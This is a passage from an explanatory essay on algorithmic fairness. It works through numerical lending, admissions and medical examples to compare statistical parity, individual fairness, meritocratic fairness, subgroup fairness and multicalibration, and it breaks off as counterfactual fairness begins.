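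Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 black applicants, and the whole difference is due to the effects of past discrimination on wealth and income. The bank's predictions are accurate, and it has not discriminated against anyone. On Hellman's view, the bank still has a reason to change its policy, because it is turning an earlier wrong into a new disadvantage.

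Statistical parity may be a poor way to act on this reason, because the bank would hurt some of the people it means to help if it ignored differences in their ability to repay. If it approved another 300 black applicants who each had a 60% chance of repaying, about 120 of them would default. This would damage their credit records and add to the harm they had already suffered from the old injustice. Cheaper or smaller loans might help them more.

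The bank could also achieve parity without helping any victims of the injustice. If it persuaded 750 wealthy black people from elsewhere to apply and approved them all, its approval rate for black applicants would rise to 60%, the same as for white applicants, but it would still refuse the same 700 people. The bank owes the duty Hellman describes to those 700, and equal approval rates don't show whether it has met that duty.

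Benjamin Eidelson is concerned with patterned inequality, his term for social and economic inequality that follows traits such as race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument as consequentialist, since it opposes perpetuating such patterns because they cause harm. His argument is closer to statistical parity than Hellman's is, because it applies even if nobody can establish how the pattern arose. It also explains why parity between races might matter when parity between left-handed and right-handed people doesn't.

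One bank's approval rates are only a small part of a society's pattern of inequality, and equalizing them could make that pattern worse if many of the new borrowers defaulted. Equalizing shares can also be a mistake if it ignores why groups differ. If their members value different careers, equal shares would work against what people want, and if the cause is bad schools, equal shares would leave the schools as they were. A consequentialist can take all of this into account, but only by choosing policies for their effects and treating parity as at most a rough guide.

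### Building a measure from its parts

None of these arguments supports statistical parity in every setting, which is a reason to design measures for particular decisions. Baumann and colleagues propose a way to do this that extends the procedure from Baumann and Heitz described in the previous section. The designer makes four choices:

1. a utility, which specifies how good or bad each result is for the people affected;
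2. the groups to compare;
3. a "claim differentiator", which is whatever gives some people a stronger claim to the benefit than others;
4. a pattern, such as equality, that the distribution between groups should follow.

For a yes-or-no decision *d* and outcome *y*, both either 0 or 1, the utility has four possible values:

u = w₁₁*dy* + w₁₀*d*(1 − *y*) + w₀₁(1 − *d*)*y* + w₀₀(1 − *d*)(1 − *y*)

Only one term is ever non-zero. Someone who gets a loan and defaults, for example, has *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, and so receives w₁₀. If the pattern is equality, people with equal claims must have the same expected utility in each group. The familiar measures are special cases:

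| Measure | What the utility depends on | Who has equal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The decision | Everyone |
| Hardt and co-authors' "equality of opportunity" | The decision | Everyone with the good outcome (others don't count) |
| Equalized odds | The decision | People with the same outcome |
| Predictive parity | The outcome | Everyone who received the positive decision (others don't count) |

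The last row shows a weakness in predictive parity as a principle of distribution. It makes people's claims depend on the decision they have received, so those claims cannot guide that decision. This doesn't affect the argument that predictions should be equally reliable for the people who use them, because that argument concerns evidence rather than distribution.

Baumann and colleagues limit the choice of groups by requiring that group membership have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. This would exclude the rooms in Hedden's coin example, because people are assigned to them at random.

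A designer could choose a pattern that requires every group to reach some minimum expected utility, or one that gives extra weight to the worst-off group. Maximin, which Rawls's difference principle made famous, instead makes the worst-off group's expected utility as high as possible. Some theories of justice do not fit the framework. Under Robert Nozick's theory, for example, whether a distribution is just depends on whether people acquired their holdings legitimately, which no pattern can express.

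Baumann and colleagues illustrate the framework with a cancer drug. They measure utility in years of healthy life lost over the following year. An untreated patient loses 0.4 years, while a treated patient loses 0.8 if the drug causes side effects and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected loss of 0.8(1 − *p*). This is less than 0.4 only when *p* is above 50%, so the hospital treats the patients whose *p* is above 50%, and no others. Fewer people in the minority group qualify, because the drug's developers tested it on an unrepresentative set of patients and it causes side effects more often in that group.

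Statistical parity would harm the people it was supposed to help here, because it counts every treatment as a benefit. It may seem a natural demand, since nobody deserves cancer more than anyone else, but to treat more minority patients, the hospital would have to include some whose *p* is below 50%. A patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.48 with the drug and 0.4 without it.

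Baumann and colleagues recommend maximin instead. With these numbers, the best policy for the minority group is to treat everyone whose *p* is above 50%. The hospital already does this, so maximin avoids the harm but gives minority patients nothing new. Their real grievance is against the developers who left people like them out of the trials, and no rule for allocating the existing drug can correct that.

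## What does it take to treat similar people similarly?

An institution can satisfy a group measure and still treat some members of the group badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) mentions firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones. Such a firm can achieve statistical parity at the interview stage while passing over a strong minority candidate for a weaker one. Dwork and colleagues propose individual fairness, which compares her with other candidates, whereas counterfactual fairness compares her with herself as a member of another group.

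### Two distances

Let M be a rule that assigns each person a chance of each outcome. For applicant x, M(x) might be a 60% chance of a loan and a 40% chance of refusal. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the similarity metric, which specifies how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and D measures how different their chances are. Two people's chances may differ only as much as the people differ in relevant ways.

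The simplest choice for D is statistical distance, which adds up the differences in chance across all outcomes and halves the total. If x has a 60% chance of a loan and y has 50%, they differ by ten percentage points on the loan and ten on refusal, so D = 0.1. With only two outcomes, D is the gap in the chance of a loan. Two applicants who are 0.1 apart may therefore differ by at most ten points, so if one has a 60% chance, the other must have between 50% and 70%.

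The other choice for D uses ratios, which makes it much stricter than statistical distance about rare outcomes. It is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the two chances of any outcome differ. A distance of 0.1 then allows a factor of about 1.105. If one applicant has a 1% chance of a loan, the other may have at most about 1.1%, whereas statistical distance would allow 11%.

### Cut-offs and lotteries

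Suppose a lender's applicants have credit scores between 600 and 700, and d is the gap between two scores divided by 100. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 650, an applicant with 650 is certain to get a loan and an applicant with 649 has no chance. Their chances differ by 1, but d is only 0.01, so the rule doesn't treat similar applicants similarly. A different cut-off would create the same problem for another pair of applicants.

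Randomization fixes this by letting the chance of approval rise gradually with the score. If the lender approves each applicant with probability (score − 600)/100, ten more points raise that probability by ten percentage points, the most the metric allows.

This makes people's chances similar, but not their results. The applicant with 649 may get a loan while the one with 650 doesn't, and neither can tell from the result whether their chances were fair. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any breach of an individual fairness notion should produce finite evidence of unfairness. Here two applicants are enough to prove a breach, but only to someone who can see how the lender set their chances.

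Some cut-offs may be fair. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, reports an objection by B. Johnson and Jordan that a precise rule that like cases be treated alike would forbid a minimum driving age. A fixed age is arbitrary for people just below it, but everyone knows it in advance, and few people would prefer a lottery for licences among 15-year-olds.

### Finding the most useful fair rule

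Giving everyone the same chance always passes the test, so the lender needs some way to choose among fair rules. Dwork and colleagues let it choose the one that serves its own interests best. Suppose it has three applicants:

| Credit score | Lender's expected gain from a loan | Chance without the fairness test | Best fair chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | −$100 | 0% | 20% |
| 650 | $50 | 100% | 60% |
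| 690 | $200 | 100% | 100% |

Neighbouring applicants are 0.4 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 40 points. If the lender gave the middle applicant a 100% chance, it would have to give the first at least 60%, and its expected gain would be at most −$60 + $50 + $200 = $190. The rule in the last column has an expected gain of $210, the most any fair rule can achieve, compared with $250 without the test.

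This is a linear program, because the expected gain and the limits are linear in the chances. Computers can solve such problems efficiently, although 1,000 applicants already make 499,500 pairs. Separating the roles is attractive because a regulator could set the metric while each lender pursued its own goals within it. But the lender's interests still determine much of the result. The middle applicant is a good risk but loses 40 points because the lender wants to avoid lending to someone else.

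### Is the principle empty?

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, connects individual fairness to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, which requires treating like cases alike. For example, judges who apply the same law to identical facts should reach the same decision. Individual fairness gets much of its appeal from this principle, because a person who fares worse than someone just like them can reasonably ask for an explanation.

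H. L. A. Hart held that the principle of treating similar people similarly needs a further criterion for when cases are alike. In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen called the principle empty without that criterion and superfluous once it is supplied. Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen's claim that statements of equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler statements of rights. For example, if everyone over 65 has a right to a bus pass, an official who refuses one to a 70-year-old violates her right, and saying that other 70-year-olds received theirs adds nothing.

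Westen is right that the principle needs outside values, because all its moral content is in the metric d. If d is 1 for every pair of people, every lending rule passes, while if d is 0 for every pair, only identical treatment passes.

He is less convincing about superfluity. Once the metric is fixed, we know that two applicants are 0.1 apart, but not what chance of a loan either should have. Nobody has a right to a chance of exactly 60%, so an applicant with a 40% chance can complain only because someone very similar has 80%. The comparison is therefore essential to the complaint.

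Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying a metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Ideally, the metric would reflect the truth about who is similar. Failing that, it would be the best approximation society can agree on, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organization. They cite Rawls for the idea that the metric should be public and open to discussion and continual refinement.

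Publicity is valuable because applicants can challenge a metric only if they know what it is. But a public metric could still reflect the prejudices of a majority. Rawls's theory bases fairness on what people would agree to under fair conditions, without knowing their own place in society, rather than on whatever a society happens to agree on.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher accepts that fairness often requires similar treatment, but he denies that similar treatment defines fairness. One reason is that treating everyone equally badly still counts as similar treatment. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded there can still complain. Defendants can also complain if the makers of a risk tool raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason.

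A defender might call such treatment unjust but not unfair. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) recounts a remark attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s. He said the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. Fleisher replies that a rejected student could call the decision *unfair* without misusing the word. The disagreement is partly about whether fairness concerns only how people are treated relative to others. On either view, a decision can pass the test and still be unacceptable.

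Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, identifies a problem that the defender cannot dismiss in this way. The definition limits how differently two people can be treated, but not which of them is treated better. The lender could give a 100% chance to the applicant who scored 610, 60% to the one who scored 650 and 20% to the one who scored 690. Every gap is the same size as before, so the rule still passes. If most of the high scorers belonged to one group, a lender could use this reversal to keep that group out.

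Fleisher next objects that metrics built from human judgments can inherit the judges' biases. Suppose that two applicants of different races are really 0.05 apart, but unconscious bias leads most judges to put them about 0.25 apart. The test then allows a gap of 25 points instead of five. Averaging the answers of a thousand judges removes random errors but not an error that most of them share. Fleisher recommends checking group measures as well, because a shared bias may show up in the totals.

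Fleisher also argues that the important moral decisions come before anyone can apply the definition. In one of his examples, a university favours white applicants because they are more likely to succeed there, partly because racism on campus holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because they have had less access to test preparation, so it treats a black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each policy satisfies the definition under some metric. Fleisher thinks the second policy is clearly better, but one needs a view about fairness to see why. This is Westen's point about emptiness. Fleisher grants that a metric could still help combine such judgments once people have made them.

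Finally, some differences may not fit on a single scale. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and their grades and SAT scores are the same. An admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire retakes the SAT and scores 20 points higher, and the committee still cannot decide. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra points should have settled the choice.

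Fleisher infers that no metric can represent the committee's values, because Bridget would have to be as far from the ideal applicant as Claire was before the retake and also as far as Claire is after it, although Claire has moved closer. The argument is weak because it assumes that two applicants whom a committee cannot rank must be equally far from the ideal. A similarity metric does not have to rank anyone. It could put Bridget and Claire 0.1 apart, which would limit the gap between their chances without implying that either is better. But someone would still have to explain why they chose 0.1 rather than 0.3, which requires weighing charity work against science prizes.

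### Asking people who is similar

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to build a metric from the answers of a fair-minded expert. The expert can easily say whether Ann is more similar to Ben or to Carol, but it is much harder to put a number on the difference. The method therefore uses as few numerical questions as possible:

1. Choose one person, say Rosa, as a reference point.
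2. Use the easy questions to sort everyone else by how far they are from Rosa.
3. Ask for the numerical distances of the first and last people in the list.
4. If those distances differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat step 3 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the first person's distance.

If Ann is 0.5 from Rosa and Ben is 0.3 from her, then Ann and Ben must be at least 0.2 apart. The method uses this minimum as their distance. It may be too low, but an underestimate only makes the fairness test stricter. If Ann and Ben were both 0.3 from Rosa, they could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 apart, and the method would treat them as identical. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the underestimation.

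Underestimates also partly resolve the case of Bridget and Claire. A committee that cannot agree on a distance could use the lowest figure that any member considers reasonable. However, the more often it does this, the closer it comes to treating everybody the same.

Ilvento's main results assume that there is one expert, or that all experts agree, and that the answers are consistent and don't change. They also assume that the expert is free of *explicit* bias, which doesn't address Fleisher's worry about unconscious bias. The 2026 paper *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* relaxes the consistency assumption. Its method also learns a metric from questions about three people at a time, but it treats the answers as probabilistic, so an expert may sometimes give the wrong one.

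Another limit is that nobody can ask experts about every pair of people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that expert similarity scores for a sample of pairs cannot guarantee fairness for all the others.

Jung and colleagues asked people directly which individuals a model should treat equally, instead of defining a similarity metric. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. In one pair, a white man of 25 had six prior offences and a black man of 29 had ten, and both faced felony charges. Participants saw each defendant's race and record but not whether police had arrested the defendant again. Someone who thought that police watch black neighbourhoods more closely could therefore discount the black man's longer record.

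The participants asked for equal treatment in 1,432 pairs altogether. For each participant, the researchers then looked for the most accurate model that kept the two predictions in every chosen pair within a set distance of each other. Some participants' choices reduced accuracy very little, while others were so restrictive that the model could do no better than a mixture of the most accurate predictions and random guesses. The number of pairs chosen explained only part of this variation. Among participants who chose about 16 pairs, the models' error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points at one setting.

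Even students at one university disagreed a great deal, which seriously weakens the hope that society will agree on a metric. COMPAS does not affect these students, and Jung and colleagues say that nobody should base changes to the tool on the students' answers. Defendants, victims and judges might disagree even more.

More recent studies divide the task into smaller questions. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* examines whether the metric should include race. In this 2025 study, crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a proposed metric counts as very similar but who have very different risk scores. By that metric, the difference in scores is unfair. If crowdworkers often consider it fair, the metric has probably left out a feature they consider relevant or included one they consider irrelevant.

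*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) treats the similarity of two COMPAS defendants and the acceptable gap between their scores as separate questions. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs for each of two populations, black and white defendants. The cards left out race, although the task's heading named the population. The majority decided whether a pair was similar, and ties counted as "not similar", which removes protection from the pairs about which people disagree most.

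### Never preferring the worse candidate

Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and Roth proposed a different individual standard in 2016, which is often called meritocratic fairness. As Binns describes it, a decision-maker must not favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. This restores the direction that the similarity test lacks. The two standards give different verdicts on several of the rules above, assuming that credit scores measure merit correctly:

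| Lending rule | Similar treatment | Meritocratic fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off at 650 | Fails | Passes |
| Chance rises gradually with the score | Passes | Passes |
| Chance falls gradually with the score | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone refused | Passes | Passes |

Meritocratic fairness requires ranking people rather than measuring the distance between them. That makes Bridget and Claire a harder case, because the committee has to know which of them is better before it can tell whether it has favoured the worse one. Meritocratic fairness also allows a tiny difference in merit to decide the whole outcome.

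The standard concerns people's true merit, which nobody can observe directly. Binns notes that applying it requires strong assumptions about how observable features relate to true merit. Fleisher mainly objects that oppression affects who has merit, so a rule that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the results of that oppression. For example, the army in Bernard Williams's warrior society would meet the standard.

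### When fair parts make an unfair whole

Both standards apply to one decision-maker at a time, while people usually deal with many. Dwork and Ilvento studied this problem for individual fairness in 2018. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart, and each of ten lenders gives the first a 10% chance of a loan and the second no chance. Every lender passes the test, but if they decide independently, the first applicant's chance of getting at least one loan is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The second's is still zero, so the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to about 65.

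Stricter limits could prevent this. If each lender kept the gap to one point, the overall gap could not exceed ten. But a lender doesn't know how many others an applicant will approach, and with limits that tight it could hardly distinguish between applicants.

A score may satisfy the test while a later decision based on it does not, as Räz notes. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart, but with a threshold of 0.5, the first applicant is refused a loan and the second gets one. Dwork and colleagues prove that fairness is preserved through any later step that depends only on an outcome their rule has drawn at random. Their guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the scores here are fixed numbers that count as similar only because they are close together.

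Stricter limits don't help when the decisions have different purposes. For example, suppose a website has space for one advertisement per visitor. An employer bids the same amount for every qualified person, and a toy shop bids more, but only for parents. Each advertiser treats people alike if they are similar for its purpose, and being a parent is a good reason to be shown an advertisement for toys. But the website sells each space to the highest bidder, so qualified people see the job advertisement only if they aren't parents.

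## Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Binns imagines an employer whose hiring model favours men. The employer adjusts the model to correct this, and a rejected man then points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. Many researchers take such cases to show that group fairness conflicts with individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020) write in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* that the two generally trade off when the groups' true scores are distributed differently.

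Suppose a lender has applicants from two groups. In group A, half have a credit score of 620 and half have 640. In group B, half have 640 and half have 660. To equalize approval rates, the lender approves the higher-scoring half of each group. It therefore approves the people in A with 640 and refuses the people in B with the same score.

### What the definitions allow

The two definitions do not contradict each other, because the lender could satisfy both by giving everyone a 50% chance of a loan. This treats similar people alike and gives both groups the same approval rate. The table compares this lottery with two other rules. As before, the distance between two applicants is the gap between their scores divided by 100, so if their scores are 20 points apart, their chances can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

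| Chance of a loan | A, 620 | A, 640 | B, 640 | B, 660 | Approval rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better half of each group | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50%, 50% |
| Same chance for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Chance rises with the score | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 30%, 50% |

The first rule satisfies only statistical parity, and the third satisfies only individual fairness. The lottery satisfies both, but it doesn't help a lender tell good risks from bad ones.

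*Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) adds a monotonicity requirement, that a person with a better score must never do worse. It states that when groups' scores are distributed differently, only giving everybody the same result satisfies individual fairness, statistical parity and monotonicity together. In the example, individual fairness requires that everyone with 640 have the same chance of approval, whichever group they are in. The two groups' approval rates can then be equal only if people with 620 and people with 660 have the same chance as each other. By monotonicity, the chance at 640 lies between those two, so all three are equal.

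This is slightly too strong as a general claim. If the groups differed only in how people below 600 were distributed, the lender could avoid the conflict by giving everyone below 600 the same low chance of a loan and increasing the chance with scores above that. The conflict is unavoidable when one group scores lower throughout and the lender wants to favour better applicants.

### How large a gap can similar treatment produce?

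Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on how far an individually fair rule can depart from statistical parity. Their limit uses the earthmover distance, which treats each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible applicants. It is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. In the example, moving the applicants at 620 to 640 and those at 640 to 660 turns group A into group B. Everyone moves 0.2, and no other way of doing this has a lower average, so the groups are 0.2 apart.

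The gap between their approval rates can then be at most 20 percentage points. To see why, we can pair each person in A with the person in B whose place they would take. Under individual fairness, two paired people's chances of approval can differ by no more than the distance between them, so the average difference over all the pairs is at most 0.2. Dwork and colleagues also prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule reaches this limit, as the third rule in the table does.

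If two groups are only 0.02 apart, every individually fair rule comes within two percentage points of statistical parity, so individual and group fairness hardly conflict. If they are 0.9 apart, individual fairness does little to protect the worse-scoring group as a whole. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a tenth of the people belong to a protected group. With 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 protected people and 90 of the 900 others fall in a low-credit cluster, which is far from everybody else under the metric. A hostile lender could show that cluster an advertisement designed to drive customers away. The lender would lose 90% of the protected group and 10% of the rest while still treating similar people alike.

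Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhou applied a method for equalizing group outcomes to the Adult dataset of census records. The method reduced individual fairness more when the groups were further apart, especially when they differed in average rather than in spread. This is expected if the chance of approval rises linearly with score, because groups with the same average score then already have the same approval rate.

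### Affirmative action

For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose keeping statistical parity between the groups but requiring similar treatment of similar people only within each group. Their method gives each member of group A a mix of stand-ins from group B. The stand-ins are as similar to that person as possible, provided that similar people in A have similar mixes and the mixes together represent everyone in B equally. The lender then chooses an individually fair rule for B alone, and each person in A receives the average chance of their stand-ins.

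In the example, applicants in A with scores of 620 and 640 are 0.2 apart, so their mixes can differ by only 20 percentage points. A's 620s might be treated as 60% like B's 640s and 40% like B's 660s, and A's 640s as 40% like B's 640s and 60% like B's 660s. If the lender gives B's 640s a 40% chance of approval and B's 660s a 60% chance, then A's 620s have a 48% chance and A's 640s have a 52% chance. Both groups have a 50% approval rate. But an applicant with a score of 640 has a 52% chance in A and a 40% chance in B, and the lender can hardly distinguish between stronger and weaker applicants in A.

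Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric. A raw score may miss potential that people could not develop because they had fewer resources, so one might count the strongest people in A as similar to the strongest in B. In the example, adding 20 points to every score in A makes the two groups identical, so every individually fair rule also satisfies statistical parity.

### Binns's diagnosis

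Binns generalizes this move. The consistency that individual fairness seems to express requires someone to decide which features matter. That decision can reflect the egalitarian concerns about unchosen disadvantages that group fairness seems to express. If a college believes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by 100 points on average, it can add 100 points to their scores before comparing applicants.

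Each belief about the cause of a disparity therefore has an individual version and a group version:

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw scores | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust structures | Similarity of scores adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

On this view, the conflict appears when someone takes the individual measure from one row and the group measure from the other, but the underlying disagreement is about why the groups differ.

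Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, based on the past behavior of similar people. Someone who wants a judge to consider each case on its own, including facts that no dataset records, should object to both individual and group fairness measures.

*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) also regards the two as complementary, because group fairness concerns attributes that should not matter and individual fairness concerns attributes that should. This is plausible only when the two kinds of attribute are uncorrelated. In the lending example, the credit score is relevant and group membership is not, but scores differ by group.

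### Does adjusting the metric remove the conflict?

Binns accepts that under an adjusted metric, like statistical parity, a man could complain that he lost a loan to a less qualified woman. But Binns argues that this complaint is valid only if the man rejects the assumption behind the adjustment.

That reply is incomplete, because 100 points is only an average. A wealthy applicant from the disadvantaged group gets the full adjustment but may have faced little adversity, while a poor applicant from the other group gets nothing and may have faced a great deal. The poor applicant can agree that the whole gap between the groups is unjust and still say that the college has treated her unfairly. Adjusting each score for the applicant's own hardship would answer her complaint. If hardship explained the whole gap, this would also close it, so in principle Binns could be right about this case. *Overcoming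 Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes this approach, correcting data at the individual level to represent an ideal world in which groups have equal base rates. But colleges can rarely measure hardship that precisely, and adjusting scores by group doesn't resolve her complaint.

An unjust cause does not always justify using an adjusted metric. In the earlier example of the congenital disorder, everyone can agree that discrimination caused the difference between the groups, yet doctors should still follow an accurate test. Loans are less clear, because a bank might have a reason to reduce an unjust inequality between groups and also a reason not to lend to people who are likely to default. Someone who accepts both reasons faces a conflict even if their beliefs about what caused the inequality are consistent.

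Conflicts can arise in the first row of the table too. Suppose a lender wants its approvals to be right equally often in every group, and its refusals too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the best rule for achieving this is generally unfair within all but one of the groups. For example, the rule might approve a random selection of the applicants in a group who are likely to repay. It would then refuse some people while approving others in the same group who are less likely to repay.

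Binns is right that individual and group fairness measures can both express a commitment to equality. He treats most of the conflict between them as a disagreement about the choice of metric. This is a better way to discuss it, but people who agree about what caused a disparity may still disagree about the metric.

### Partial corrections

Many disparities probably have both just and unjust causes. For intermediate views, Zehlike and colleagues offer a method that uses optimal transport to move each group's scores towards a common distribution. This distribution, called the barycenter, is as close as possible to the original distributions in a least-squares sense. A number θ between 0 and 1 determines how far the scores move.

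With two equally large groups, the barycenter in the lending example has half its scores at 630 and half at 650. If θ is 1, both groups receive exactly those scores and statistical parity holds. If θ is 0, nothing changes. Values in between divide the 20-point difference:

| θ | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Gap between group averages | Gap between people who both had 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
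| 0 | 620, 640 | 640, 660 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 625, 645 | 635, 655 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 630, 650 | 630, 650 | 0 | 20 |

When the method narrows the gap between the groups by some number of points, two people from different groups who started with the same score end up that many points apart. The method preserves the ranking within each group, but not between groups.

Choosing θ is a moral decision. Hacker and colleagues suggest a low value when the scores are probably correct and the decision does not affect basic resources or capabilities, and a higher one when bias may have affected the scores or when basic resources are at stake. They note that American law prohibits employers from adjusting individual test results by race, which makes the method hard to justify in American hiring.

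The method's guarantees may fail for groups of fewer than several hundred people. If a group that is usually disadvantaged happens to score better than the barycenter, a high θ backfires by taking away part of that group's lead.

### Who bears the departures from justice?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that group and individual measures serve different purposes. Most theories of justice specify what each individual should receive, but no real system gives everyone exactly that. One should therefore ask how far people's results depart from the ideal and whether the departures fall systematically on some group. Hertweck and colleagues think group measures are for answering the second question.

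Passing a test of individual fairness does not guarantee passing a test of group fairness, or vice versa. Suppose 100 students all deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to the five who belong to a certain group. Across the whole class, the grades are close to what justice requires, because 95 students got the right one, but comparing the groups' averages exposes the bias. A lottery for loans gives the groups equal prospects, but many individuals do not get what they deserve.

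This is also why replacing "person" with "group" is not enough to turn a theory about individuals into a group measure. Take the view that everyone should have enough, and suppose each patient needs one pill to recover. If 5 people in a group of 100 get 20 pills each and the other 95 get half a pill each, the average is about 1.5 pills, but 95 people stay ill. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that gets enough.

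If a system treated everyone exactly as justice requires, it would treat no group unjustly. *What's in a Query* (2025) proves an approximate version of this for rankings. For certain measures of unfairness, a group's treatment is never further from the ideal than the worst-treated individual's. This guarantee is weak if even a few people are treated very unfairly.

In practice, the two aims can still compete. One model might wrong 2 people in group A and 18 in group B, while another wrongs 12 in each. The first wrongs fewer people, but the second spreads the wrongs evenly between the groups. Hertweck and colleagues consider how to balance these aims a moral question. One option they mention is to require the groups to be equal and then choose the model that comes closest to justice for individuals.

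Their account explains well why people care about both kinds of measure, but it doesn't fully explain why the pattern matters. Each of the five students loses as much from an undeserved C as they would if the other four belonged to different groups. Perhaps the pattern matters because it suggests a common cause that will harm the same people again. This fits with Hertweck and colleagues' view that a gap between groups is a sign of possible structural injustice. If so, a gap with an innocent cause, like the one between Hedden's two rooms of coins, may not be unjust.

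### Smaller and smaller groups

One can apply group measures to many smaller groups instead of choosing between large groups and individuals. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population divided equally between black and white people and, within each race, between men and women. A model selects all the black men and all the white women, but rejects every black woman and every white man. It still satisfies statistical parity for both race and sex, because it selects half of each race and half of each sex.

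Their definition, subgroup fairness, covers every group in a large collection, such as all combinations of race, sex and age. For statistical parity, it requires that for each group

share of the population × gap from the overall selection rate ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. A similar condition covers false positive rates. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up a quarter of the population may have a selection rate at most four percentage points from the overall rate. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit is 50 points. A group that makes up 1% has no protection at all.

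Checking the condition is difficult because 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated subgroup is essentially as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always succeed, but ordinary learning methods often work. Using data about crime in American communities, the researchers trained models whose false positive rates were approximately equal across a very large collection of groups defined by 18 attributes.

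In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) do something similar for calibration. Their condition, multicalibration, requires scores to be approximately calibrated for every large enough group that a computation of limited complexity can identify. Their algorithm looks for a group whose scores are wrong on average, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more such groups.

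The lender who scored everyone in the South of the city at a 30% risk of default would violate multicalibration if the data included credit histories, because Southern residents with good histories default only 5% of the time and a simple computation can identify them. But if the lender never collected credit histories, multicalibration could not help these residents. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also say that multicalibration doesn't correct unfair data.

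Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, unlike equalizing error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genetics company should not lower its risk predictions for Ashkenazi Jews to equalize error rates, but it should not rely on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration requires the company to look for differences in risk within each population. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* applies the same idea to treating similar people similarly. Its guarantee covers sets of comparisons that a limited computation can identify, rather than every pair of people.

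None of these guarantees extends to every possible group, because the people an imperfect model gets wrong are themselves a group. Multicalibration therefore does not resolve Hu's objection about choosing the right reference class. Smaller groups also require more data. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, halving the minimum group size multiplies the number of records needed by about 2.8.

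For a group of one, calibration would require knowing that person's true risk. Kearns and colleagues observe that meritocratic fairness likewise amounts to a requirement about error rates for groups of one. A court can count how many of 500 defendants with short records are arrested again, but it sees only one outcome for each defendant, which cannot show whether a score of 0.4 was right.

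## Would the decision have been the same had the person belonged to another group?

Counterfactual fairness compares a person's prediction with the one the same person would have received as a member of another group. This is hard to check because the person was never in that other group. Working out the second prediction requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what.

### Computing a counterfactual

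In the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a structural causal model contains observable variables, such as a person's group and test score, and unobserved background factors, such as ability. An equation for each observable variable determines its value from other observable variables and background factors. The observable variables do not cause the background factors.

Suppose a university's entrance test gives one group an unearned advantage. Let A be 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else:

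score = ability + 10 × A

An advantaged applicant scores 70. Finding out what she would have scored in the other group takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from the evidence. Her ability must be 60.
2. Change the protected attribute and leave the background factors alone, so A becomes 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. Her score would have been 60.

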